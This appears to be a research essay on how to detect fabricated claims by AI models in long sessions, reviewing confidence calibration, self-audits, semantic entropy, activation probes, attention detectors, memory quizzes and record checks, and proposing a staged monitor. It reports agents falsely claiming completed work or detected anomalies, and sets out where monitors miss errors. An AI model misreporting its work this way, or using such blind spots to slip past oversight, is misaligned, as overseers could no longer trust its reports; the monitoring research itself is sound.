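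Even a well-designed version is a poor detector of individual fabrications. Anyone who can show a model valid evidence against a claim already knows that the claim is wrong, so they don't need the model's response to detect the error. Someone without that knowledge can still contradict the model, but a model should hold firm against bare contradiction when its claim is sound. A model's giving way also doesn't mean that the original claim was harmless, since the report of the credential flaw had stood for sixty turns before the model withdrew it.

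How a model responds to correction is more useful for deciding what to do about a fabrication than for detecting one. If the model reliably accepts evidence and keeps the correction, the session can probably continue. If the false claim keeps returning, it may be safer to start again from the original sources.

### The cost of asking

Correcting a patient can do harm. *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions* (Bortolotti and Sullivan‐Bissett, 2018) discusses people with dementia who lose confidence and withdraw from conversation when others correct them. One controversial method of care advises never contradicting them, and the Alzheimer's Society in Britain has criticized the method as systematic deception.

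The main danger of asking a model "Are you sure?" is that it will abandon sound claims. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 claims in a session are fabricated, and a monitor asks the question about every claim. If the model responded as Qwen3-4B did with long replies, it would correct about 22 of the 50 fabrications and abandon about 129 of the 950 sound claims. Those rates come from exam questions and a small model, so a real session could go better or worse. But when most claims are sound, abandoning even a small share of them can outweigh the corrections.

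The question also becomes part of the session and can affect everything that follows, including what a monitor is trying to observe. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers added a final exchange to a conversation about chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions). The user told the model that it had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to report any problems, and the model criticized its own replies. The exchange partly reversed the changes in the model's internal activity that had built up over the conversation.

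One way to avoid this is to copy the session and ask the question in the copy. Copying a conversation requires only the text and the model's settings, but copying an agent's session also requires separate copies of the files and accounts the agent can change. Otherwise, a test question could lead the agent to delete real work.

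## Do stated confidence and internal states reveal fabrication?

People are confident about most of their true memories, so high confidence alone doesn't indicate confabulation. Gilboa's four confabulating patients stood out because they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. With a language model, it is therefore more useful to check whether confidence falls when the model is wrong. A monitor can look for this in the model's stated confidence, in how much its answers vary, or in its internal activity.

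### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 percent of the claims it makes with 80 percent confidence should be true. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, of which 80 are true:

| | Confidence in the 80 true claims | Confidence in the 20 false claims | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.5 |
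| Model B | 95% | 60% | 88% | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the false claims. Model B is overconfident overall, yet a threshold of 70 percent would catch all 20 false claims. A monitor needs a gap in confidence between true and false claims, as Model B has, and the monitor's designers can correct the inflated confidence scores later.

For the same reason, a good average match between confidence and accuracy is weak evidence that confidence reveals fabrication. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) reports high scores on this match for recent models, such as 0.92 out of 1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.94 for GLM-5. A model that is nearly always right may score well by being confident every time, even when it is wrong.

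### Models that audit themselves

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested whether models can identify details they invented about users. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 people, for example that someone is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat. The models then did six writing tasks for each person, including a dating profile and a description of the person's home. In a separate turn, each model listed the claims in its own text and marked those that went beyond the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the 12, judged 143,616 claims from the same texts.

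The judge classed 35 to 49 percent of each model's claims as over-inference, meaning they rested on a stereotype or on nothing. A person who checked 400 claims agreed with this yes-or-no judgement 95 percent of the time. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Over-inference it reported | Over-inference the judge found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 41% | 45% |
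| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58% | 43% |

Models that reported less over-inference tended to show more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60 across the 12 models. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no such relationship. The correlation also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, and without them the published figures give only about −0.33. The study is much better evidence against choosing a model because it reports few problems, since Qwen3-8B reported the fewest and had the most.

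Self-audits were more useful for comparing texts by the same model. They identified texts with more over-inference than the model's median, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.83 and above 0.75 for nine of the 12 models. Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing the task, since over-inference averaged 58 percent in descriptions of homes and 27 percent in gift suggestions. A model could therefore do fairly well by reporting more problems in every home description than in gift suggestions.

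The models were far more accurate when Sun and colleagues asked them only to list what they could infer from the three facts. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of these inferences incorrect. Evidently the models could often identify what the evidence supported but went beyond it when asked for a vivid text.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

A program can also estimate uncertainty without asking the model about it. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much the meaning of an answer changes when the model answers again. In its simplest version, it works like this:

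1. The program asks the same question several times, usually ten, and lets the model choose at random among likely words.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "G12C" and "the G12C variant" count as one.
3. It calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

Semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group, and Σ means a sum over all groups. If a model answers the question about sotorasib ten times, and six answers name G12C and four name G12D, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If the answers split into groups of four, three, two and one, the entropy is 1.28. If all ten agree, it is zero.

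Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for a version that treats every difference in wording as a different answer. Grouping errors can cause false alarms. When a model was asked when BSkyB's digital service began, some of its answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

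Longer texts take much more work, because the program has to split them into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and collect new answers to every question. With two questions per claim and three new answers to each, a turn with 30 claims would need 180 new answers.

A more basic problem is that a wrong answer repeated in every sample has an entropy of zero, the same as a correct answer repeated in every sample. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12 percent of a small Llama model's hallucinations on one question set were identical in all ten samples. Kim and colleagues studied confident errors that persist through every rephrasing. When the models were allowed to answer "I don't know", seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of these errors on average, although the miss rate varied widely between detectors.

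Long sessions probably make this worse. Once the claim about mixed-up credentials was in the conversation, new samples generated from that conversation might well have repeated it every time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a similar effect within single answers from four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. When one unsupported claim directly followed another, its semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower than the first claim's in the run. These follow-on claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones. Because Chakrabarti compared unsupported claims only with each other, the result doesn't show how many of them a detector would miss.

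A model's uncertainty about individual words may still give some indication of errors in long texts. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that, for two Qwen3 models, this uncertainty was 12 to 19 percent higher in passages with consistency errors than in the stories as a whole. These averages are close enough that the uncertainty levels of sound and faulty passages could overlap a lot.

### Reading internal activity

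As a model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the token belongs to a fabrication. It needs labelled examples for training, but can then run while the model writes, with almost no extra computation.

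*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trained probes mainly on long answers full of names, dates and citations that another model had checked by web search. A stronger version of the probe also adds small trained adjustments to the model itself. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
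| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes transferred well to the medical and mathematics collections, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Transfer from short texts to long ones was weaker. In a separate test on a smaller Llama model, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

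Even the stronger probe would raise many false alarms. It caught 72 percent of the fabricated details in long factual answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest. If 5 percent of details were fabricated, just over a quarter of those it flagged would be fabrications. Its training labels were also imperfect, since the labelling program missed 19 percent of the errors that the researchers had planted and flagged 16 percent of the details they had left unchanged. The probe detects invented names, dates and similar details, so it might not flag a false claim such as "I ran the test", where every word refers to something real.

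Other results are less favourable to probes. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a model's confidence in its output was a better detector than a probe for all six models above 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157 AUROC. Answer length may explain part of the disagreement. In the study of long answers, the linear probe was clearly better than a simple measure of word-level uncertainty on long answers, but slightly worse on short trivia for the smaller Llama model (0.92 against 0.94).

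A probe can also score well by detecting features of the question. For example, the model is less likely to know the answer to a question that mentions a recent year, and the probe may be picking up the year. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore compared probes with classifiers that did not use the model's internal activity. On 784 questions, the activity of Qwen3-1.7B predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points better than information about the question did, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two other question sets, and about 81 percent of it remained when a probe trained on one set was tested on another. For Qwen and Gemma, the advantage collapsed when the questions changed. This control serves the same purpose as Gilboa's comparison patients, and without it a high AUROC may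 be weak evidence about the model's internal state.

### Attention to the sources

Other detectors look at which earlier text a model is using. To predict a token, the model gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes. It does this in many parallel units called attention heads. Lookback Lens, a detector from 2024, compares two totals for each head:

Lookback ratio = attention to the sources ÷ (attention to the sources + attention to the model's own text)

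The output-to-grounding ratio counts the material a model has received, while the attention ratio is meant to show how much of the model's attention goes to that material. A low attention ratio in certain heads can be a warning of hallucination. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also links hallucination to attention that settles on the model's own words.

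But sound reasoning also uses earlier words. If an answer takes someone's date of birth from a document and then works out their age, the age depends directly on the date already in the answer and only indirectly on the document. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that allows for this. An open model processes the finished answer twice, once with the documents and once without. The detector measures how each token's activations change, and how much of that change remains after subtracting the documents' influence through earlier words. A classifier then uses both measures to judge the token.

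The detector reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 for individual tokens on answers labelled by people, and 0.82 to 0.84 on answers with cruder automatic labels. An ordinary probe that saw the answer only with the documents scored 0.88 to 0.89 on the first set, so most of the signal was available without the comparison. Furumai and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same kinds of questions, so these results don't show how well it would work on a new subject. It also treats correct knowledge from outside the documents as ungrounded, which makes it better suited to a customer-service assistant than a general one. In a long session, the monitor would have to keep its own copies of documents that have dropped out of the context window.

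### New models and long sessions

Developers replace models often, and a detector trained on one may fail on the next. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on five of six models and tested them on the sixth, using each model in turn as the test model.

| Detector | Average AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Probe on activations | 0.514 |
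| Probability of the chosen words | 0.598 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Lookback Lens and the probe did little better than guessing because similar attention heads sit in different places in different models. For one hallucinated word, a head in layer 30 of a Llama model gave a near-maximal signal, while the head in the same position in a Mistral model gave none. LEMON looks for patterns that don't depend on how the heads are numbered. On ten more models and two new question sets, it averaged 0.677, whereas word probabilities fell to 0.538. That is a real improvement for a detector that needs no new labels, but it's well below what the best detectors achieve on familiar models.

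In the study of long answers, probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when tested on text from other models. In that study, the probe's own model processed the other model's text, so the probe always worked with familiar activations, whereas Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied the probe to the other model's activations. Companies that want to keep a detector when they change models could therefore keep the old model to process the new model's text, but they would have to run it on every turn.

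Attention measures also become harder to compute as the text gets longer. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, and *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes full attention maps as impractical for longer outputs. LEMON added only 6 to 8 percent to the running time on a short example. It updates its calculation token by token, but each update takes longer as the text grows.

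These detectors were mostly tested on single answers, so good results may not carry over to turn 139 of a session. A model's internal activity can change considerably over a conversation, as the experiment with the chakra conversation showed. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) tracks these changes from turn to turn and intervenes when they suggest drift, but a model can drift without fabricating anything.

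Stated uncertainty may also become less reliable as a session goes on. *HalluWorld* (2026) questioned models after they had run different numbers of commands in computer tasks. As the number of commands grew, hallucination rates rose most clearly on questions about uncertainty, and little or not at all on most other kinds of question. The middle of the longest sessions had been cut to save space, so missing evidence could explain some of the rise.

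In a trial by Sun and colleagues that covered only two people, models updated a profile of a user over eight rounds. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125, though the instructions encouraged this growth by telling the models to keep earlier attributes. Even so, the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in the profile of someone who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

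### Another model as judge

A second model doesn't share the first one's internal state, but it may also fail to detect the error. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß et al., 2025) took 1,001 answers from a science forum and used a model to introduce a subtle error into each, such as replacing DNA with RNA. People then checked that the altered answers were plausible and wrong. The models judging the answers had to rely on their own knowledge.

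| Accuracy | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one answer | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Choosing between the original and the altered answer | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Finding the replaced term | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on the first two tasks. When the models pointed to the wrong place, about 61 percent of their choices were unrelated to the error. Asking them to reason step by step, with examples, didn't help, and it made Gemma 3 27B worse at judging single answers.

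All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The planted errors are also small changes to answers that people wrote, and a model's own fabrications may be easier or harder to spot. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a person 95 percent of the time in the study of user profiles, probably partly because it is a newer model and partly because it was given the three facts. Comparing a claim with a short source is much easier than knowing whether RNA belongs in a sentence.

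### Is this the check that patients lose?

Schnider and Moscovitch both describe a check that acts before deliberate thought, and some models have a similarly early signal. In *Detection Without Correction*, probes on models above about a billion parameters worked best before the model had produced any output. Kazei also predicted, before any output, whether Gemma 2 2B would decline a question or answer it wrongly. These predictions were 16 percentage points better than predictions based only on information about the question. The advantage was 7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and too small to distinguish from noise for Llama 3.2 3B.

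The signal is closer to Moscovitch's feeling of rightness than to Schnider's filter for the present, because it concerns whether the model will answer correctly or answer at all. Researchers could look for a counterpart to the filter by giving a model a file and later a changed version, then testing whether the model's activations distinguish claims based on the old version from claims based on the new one.

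Patients and models are less alike in what happens next. In both theories, patients confabulate because the check fails, and they feel no doubt. In a model, a probe can sometimes detect a warning signal that doesn't stop the model from fabricating an answer.

Strengthening the signal doesn't supply the right answer either. In *Detection Without Correction*, pushing activations along the direction the probe had found corrected no hallucinations in any of seven models. Kazei had more success getting Qwen3-1.7B to decline. Pushing its activations made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of them became refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words worked just as well. Pushing the activations the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact, so in this small model the signal seems to affect whether it attempts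 an answer, not what information it contains.

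## What do memory tests and independent records show that the text does not?

The radiologist who believed MG's story could have quizzed him about that morning or checked the hospital's admission records. Similarly, a tester can question a language model about earlier parts of its session, or compare its claims with a record it didn't write.

### Questions about the session's past

In the two-run picture task, patients who acted on false ideas often mistook pictures from the first run for repeats in the second. A session contains similar material whenever something in it changes. Suppose a user is planning a conference with a model. She uploads a budget, then replaces it with one that raises the venue deposit from €4,000 to €6,000. The old figure is familiar but no longer current. A tester could ask about it, along with other things that the session did or didn't contain:

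| What the question tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the user said | Did the user ask for a vegetarian menu? | Yes |
| Who said it | Did the user say that 200 people would come? | No, the model assumed it |
| Which version is current | Is the deposit €4,000 in the current budget? | No, that was the first version |
| What never occurred (plausible lure) | Did the user mention a discount from the caterer? | No |
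| What never occurred (implausible lure) | Did the user ask to hold the conference in a submarine? | No |

The correct answers have to come from the stored messages and files. If they came from the model's own summary, an error in the summary would count as the truth.

The test needs both plausible and implausible lures. Gilboa's confabulating patients stood out because they accepted implausible ones, but a model might easily reject an implausible lure, such as the submarine, and still accept a plausible one, such as the discount.

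### A proposed score

The clinical score for temporal context confusion measures how much false positives increase relative to hits from one run to the next. The following version for AI sessions is a proposal that nobody has validated on language models.

1. While the first version of a document is in use, the tester asks 40 yes-or-no questions about it. The right answer to 20 of them is yes. The other 20 are lures that mention details the session has never contained.
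2. After the user replaces the document, the tester asks 40 questions about the current version. Again, the right answer to 20 is yes. This time the 20 lures mention details that were true of the first version but aren't true of the second.
3. In each round, the tester counts the hits (correct "yes" answers) and the false positives ("yes" answers to lures).

With made-up figures, two sessions might compare like this:

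| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 18 hits, 2 false positives | 12 hits, 6 false positives |
| Second round | 16 hits, 8 false positives | 12 hits, 7 false positives |
| Score | 8/16 − 2/18 = 0.39 | 7/12 − 6/12 = 0.08 |

Session B does worse on the document overall, but replacing the document hardly changes its performance. Session A does well until the document is replaced, then confuses the old version with the new one.

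The clinical cutoff of 0.3 doesn't apply to this test because the picture task had two chances of a false positive for every possible hit, while this version has one, which changes the size of the ratios. The score is also imprecise with so few questions. One more false positive in Session A's second round would raise its score by 0.06. The tester should add some details to the second round that never appeared anywhere. If Session A accepts those as readily as the old ones, it has become more inclined to say "yes" and isn't confusing the versions.

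Even a reliable score wouldn't identify which of the model's claims are false. Some patients who don't confabulate also score high on the picture task, and sessions in which the model mixes up versions may likewise contain no serious fabrication.

A good score doesn't rule out false reports in a session either. The model that reported the credential mix-up read the test session correctly when asked for proof, so it might well have passed a general quiz while its false report was still uncorrected. A question about that report, such as whether the test session had recorded a mix-up, would have been more useful.

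### Terminal records with known answers

The nearest existing test is the part of *HalluWorld* that uses terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands. An agent based on GPT-4o mini worked on 110 software tasks in a real Linux system, while the researchers recorded both the screen output and the changes to files. GPT-5.4 then wrote questions that the file changes could settle. After filtering, 529 questions remained, including 187 designed to catch models that rely on an outdated value when the terminal shows a newer one. Other questions had no definite answer, and the model being tested had to say so. A program with fixed rules, rather than a language model, scored the replies.

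| Share of wrong answers | All questions | Memory | Not enough evidence to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.9% | 2.8% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 10.2% | 5.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 15.7% | 10.2% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 34.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.8% | 57.4% | 53.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.5% | 49.1% | 73.1% |

The top three models did better than the rest partly because the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256. The columns are easier to compare within a model. GPT-5.5 got about three memory questions wrong but made a definite claim in nearly a quarter of the cases where the evidence didn't allow one. A test made up only of outdated values would therefore miss the main weakness of strong models.

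A tester can't rely on a simpler setting either. GPT-5.5 got only 0.1 percent of the questions about uncertainty wrong in small artificial worlds made of grid squares.

In the grid worlds, a written statement could also interfere with what a model had observed. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 made errors on 42.0 percent of questions when a notice board correctly described the rules, and on 28.4 percent without the board. In other levels, models relied on boards that were out of date or wrong. A summary in a long session is also a written statement about earlier events, so it could have a similar effect, but the researchers didn't test summaries.

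The main limitation for judging sessions is that the models answered questions about another agent's work, so they had no inventions of their own to defend or repeat. GPT-5.4 also rated whether its own questions had clear answers, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. And the researchers didn't examine whether the models that failed the questions also fabricated more in their own tasks. Without evidence of that link, a memory test is useful for measuring how well a model keeps track of a session, but not for detecting fabrication.

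### True memories in the wrong place

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use true information where it doesn't belong, much as the psychiatrist did when she left her therapy sessions. Assistants such as ChatGPT can store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. The researchers gave 18 models 4 to 16 such facts and then a new question.

In 200 of the tests, some stored facts came from an unrelated part of the user's life, such as schooling when the question was about health. In another 200, the facts included the user's beliefs or identity, and the question called for an objective answer. A language model judged whether the facts had distorted the reply. The median failure rate was 53 percent for unrelated facts and 97 percent for beliefs and identity.

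These rates don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of facts and questions that made several models fail. The failures also differ from temporal context confusion, because the stored facts were still true and a reply can bring in an irrelevant fact without claiming anything false.

The control is the most useful part for a session test. It consists of a further 100 tests in which a good answer needed the stored facts, so a model couldn't do well overall by ignoring its memory. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first two sets, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the control. Hits have the same purpose in the proposed session score, because a model that answered "no" to every question would accept no outdated details but would also have no hits.

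### Comparing claims with a record

Checking claims against a record takes four steps:

1. Split the output into claims small enough to check one at a time.
2. For each claim, find the log entry, file or document that should support it.
3. Judge whether it does.
4. Flag the claims without support, and separate those that the record contradicts from those that it doesn't cover.

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, describe a case that suits this method. A user asked a group of agents whether the water flow in a cooling machine, Chiller 6, had shown anything unusual in one week of April 2020. One agent downloaded the data. A second ran a tool for detecting anomalies, which returned nothing at all. A third agent then told the user that there had been anomalies. Its answer rests on three claims:

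| Claim | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agents retrieved the data | The download command and the saved file | Supported |
| They ran the anomaly detector | The command | Supported |
| The detector found anomalies | An empty result | Unsupported |

The log shows an empty result, so the agents had no basis for saying that the water flow was abnormal. That is enough to call the answer a fabrication, even though the log doesn't prove that the flow was normal. The same reasoning applies to the report of the credential flaw, where the test session was empty.

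Overstating completed work seems to be a common problem among agents. An automated analysis of 881 runs on *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that monitor industrial equipment, found 122 cases in which an agent claimed to have completed more than it had.

### Checking commands before they run

A coding agent's command may assume that a certain file exists or that a piece of software offers a certain function, and these assumptions are simple enough for an ordinary program to check. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) calls a command a hallucinated tool call when such an assumption is false. In one example, the agent tries to import "env" from a module that contains only "Env".

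A study of 4,398 runs by coding agents found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9 percent of them. The share was 46.6 percent among failed runs and 32.3 percent among runs that solved their task. Failed runs made up about four fifths of the sample, so the overall figure would be lower for agents that usually succeed. The rate per command was about 8 percent (9,595 of 120,801).

These numbers include more than fabrication. Over a third of the hallucinated calls gave the agent's text editor a faulty file path. An agent may reasonably try a likely path to check whether a file exists. It fabricates if it then reports the file's contents without having read them.

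Shan and colleagues built a detector that intercepts each command before it runs, identifies what the command assumes, and checks those assumptions against the actual files. If the check is inconclusive, the detector lets the command through. On 2,508 commands labelled by people, 94 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity and is low if either is low, was 0.817 out of 1. These two figures imply that its sensitivity, the share of commands with false assumptions that it caught, was about 72 percent. The best language model they tried as a judge had an F1 of 0.604 and typically took 17.7 seconds per command, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the detector.

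The precision would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers took the test commands from failed runs and chose them by looking for error messages, so bad commands were more common than usual. In a trial on 79 tasks where agents had made such errors, the warnings cut running time by 15.8 percent without reducing the number of tasks solved.

A detector of this kind wouldn't have caught the false report about Chiller 6. The command to run the anomaly tool was valid, and the fabrication came afterwards, in the report to the user.

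### Checking what the model reports

Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, studied reports of this kind. They built 48,741 examples, each with a user's request, a tool's output and the model's answer. Some answers contradict the tool's output, add unsupported details, leave out something the user needed or offer an action that no available tool can perform. The researchers created many of these errors by editing the tool's output instead of the answer. For example, a tool converts a colour code into amounts of red, green and blue. If they delete the red and blue values from its output, an answer that still gives all three contains two unsupported numbers.

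At first, a detector could have done well on this collection without using the tool's output. Of the answers that offered an impossible action, 99 percent ended with a phrase beginning "Would you like". Answers with unsupported additions were longer than sound ones, and answers with omissions were shorter.

Ivanov and colleagues replaced the telltale phrase. To control for length, they added examples that kept a faulty answer word for word but changed the tool's output or the request so that the answer became correct. The same text is then right in one example and wrong in another, so a detector has to compare it with the record. Studies of answer length and style would be more convincing with a control like this.

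The table shows F1 scores for two tasks, finding the exact words that are wrong and classifying the answer as a whole.

| Detector | Finding the wrong words | Classifying the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B trained on this collection | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6, no special training | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-2B trained on answers from retrieved documents | 0.44 | 0.72 |
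| Lookback Lens, trained on news summaries | 0.35 | 0.49 |

A small trained model beat much larger ones, so training on the right kind of data matters. But the training and test examples came from the same editing process, so the 0.95 may partly reflect the detector learning to recognize the researchers' edits. For GPT-4o, contradictions were the hardest errors to locate (0.51, compared with 0.78 for impossible offers). A wrong number in an otherwise correct sentence is easy to overlook, even when the right number is available.

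Hallucinations are even harder to detect in longer records. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced HaluCheck, a collection of about 42,000 pairs of sound and faulty examples in English and Chinese. For the part about agents, the researchers took records of real agent work and planted errors in the planning, the tool calls or the reading of results. They then asked 14 models whether each record contained a hallucination. Answering "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50 percent. The best score was 72.4 percent in English and 64.6 percent in Chinese.

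None of the 14 models had special training for the task, which helps explain why they did much worse than the trained detector in ToolHACE. They also had to follow a whole record instead of comparing one answer with one result. Splitting the output into claims and finding the matching log entry for each one first should make the judgement easier, but HaluCheck didn't test that.

### Did clarity predict hallucination?

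Badave and colleagues report a much better result from a much simpler signal. They collected 225 runs by six models on AssetOpsBench tasks. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 68 percent of the runs. Each run also had up to five yes-or-no quality ratings, and the researchers tested how well each rating predicted the reviewers' verdict in the 213 runs with complete ratings.

| Rating | Hallucinations if yes | Hallucinations if no | AUROC |
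|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and justified reasoning | 9.1% | 94.3% | 0.908 |
| Verified result | 6.4% | 91.0% | 0.863 |
| Completed task | 2.3% | 90.0% | 0.853 |
| Correct data | 43.0% | 89.6% | 0.771 |
| Correct order of agents | 43.7% | 86.6% | 0.738 |

The best detector they trained on the runs reached only 0.689. They conclude that such ratings are the most practical way to detect hallucinations while agents work.

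That conclusion holds only if the ratings are available during a run and independent of the verdicts, and both conditions are doubtful. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model judges clarity, hallucination and four other qualities. AssetOpsBench's instructions for judging three of these qualities include the expected answer. If the judge also had the expected answer when rating clarity, as seems likely, it could have marked a run as unclear because the run's answer was wrong. Nobody has the expected answer during a real session. Badave and colleagues also write that the ratings come at the end of a run, which is too late to interrupt it.

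The definitions also overlap. The researchers describe a run without the clarity mark as lacking "clear, grounded reasoning", but their definition of hallucination includes reasoning without grounds. The most common type of hallucination in their study includes skipping a required step or claiming success too early. A run with either fault would naturally also get a "no" for completing the task, so the ratings and the verdicts partly measure the same thing.

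The reviewers weren't fully independent of the automated judge either. The file for each run included a language model's verdict on whether and where the run contained a hallucination, and reviewers had instructions to ignore it at first. Similarly, the raters in the trial of the caregiver list knew each patient's diagnosis. The reviewers disagreed with the verdict in 48 of 224 runs, so they didn't just copy it, but it may have influenced some close decisions.

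Even if the result is taken at face value, a flag from the clarity rating would be less reliable where hallucinations are rare. The published percentages imply that the rating caught 149 of 154 runs with hallucinations and wrongly flagged 9 of 59 without. At those rates, if only 5 percent of runs contained a hallucination, about a quarter of flagged runs would contain one.

A fair test would have someone rate clarity from the text alone, without the expected answer, and have other people check the claims against the log. The ratings might be much less accurate for identifying ungrounded claims under those conditions, because a sentence like "Yes, anomalies were detected" is clear whether or not the log supports it.

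### Where records fall short

A missing log entry is good evidence that a command wasn't run only if the log is complete. If the software records every command, the lack of any test run contradicts "I ran the test". If it keeps only the last hundred, a missing entry is weak evidence, because the test may have run earlier.

Checking a claim also requires the right record. A file that an agent created because of a claim, like the empty one for AI Village's mailing list, is not evidence for that claim. Timing matters too, because a file that exists now may not have existed when the agent claimed to have read it. Before labelling each command, Shan and colleagues replayed the agent's earlier edits to restore the files to their state at the time of the command. If a faulty tool returns a wrong result, an accurate record of that result still supports a false claim.

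Someone or something also has to judge whether a record supports a claim. In the study of industrial agents, the language model used to detect hallucinations found 78 of the 95 cases in which agents skipped or invented steps. It found only 3 of the 17 in which they referred to something that had never appeared, which is the type of error closest to a false memory. The model may have missed some of these partly because its instructions described this type as a reference to things that don't exist, while the study's own definition also covers earlier results that never occurred.

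Careful checking is slow. The reviewers needed 8 to 12 minutes per run. If a language model took 17.7 seconds per claim, as the best judge of coding commands did, checking an answer with 30 claims one at a time would take almost nine minutes. Simple checks of files and commands take almost no time, but they cover only claims that a program can turn into a yes-or-no question about the system.

Many claims have no record to check them against. A log can show that a server stopped at noon, but it may not show why. It can't confirm a forecast, and it doesn't support a derivation of the mortgage formula, even a correct one. Like the detector in *CORTEX*, ToolHACE counts sound background knowledge as an error if the tool's output doesn't support it.

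## How should a monitor for long sessions be built and tested?

Checking every claim against records would take too long in a session of several hundred turns. Signals that take little compute are fast enough, but none of them shows that a claim lacks support. A monitor can use these signals to choose which claims to check, then use the records to determine whether those claims are fabricated.

### A monitor in stages

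Such a monitor could work like this:

1. After every turn, a program computes the cheap signals, such as the recent output-to-grounding ratio, any shift in style that the request doesn't explain, and a probe's score if one is available.
2. If a signal crosses its threshold, the turn goes to a record check. So does every turn in which the model reports something it did or observed, and a small random sample of all other turns.
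3. The record check compares the turn's claims with the logs, files and documents.
4. The monitor reports a fabrication only if this check confirms it. Claims that the check can't settle stay marked as unverified.

The random sample shows what the signals miss. Without it, nobody would look at the unflagged turns.

Staged designs already exist for other kinds of monitoring. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) describes a probe that uses little compute and passes selected cases to a more compute-intensive model within a fixed budget. Staging removes false alarms much better than it prevents misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 turns with 50 fabrications, the first signal flagged 40 fabrications and 95 sound turns. If the record check confirms 90 percent of the fabrications it receives and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the sound turns, the monitor reports about 38 turns, 36 of which are fabrications.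 It misses the other 14 fabrications, ten of them because the first signal never flagged them.

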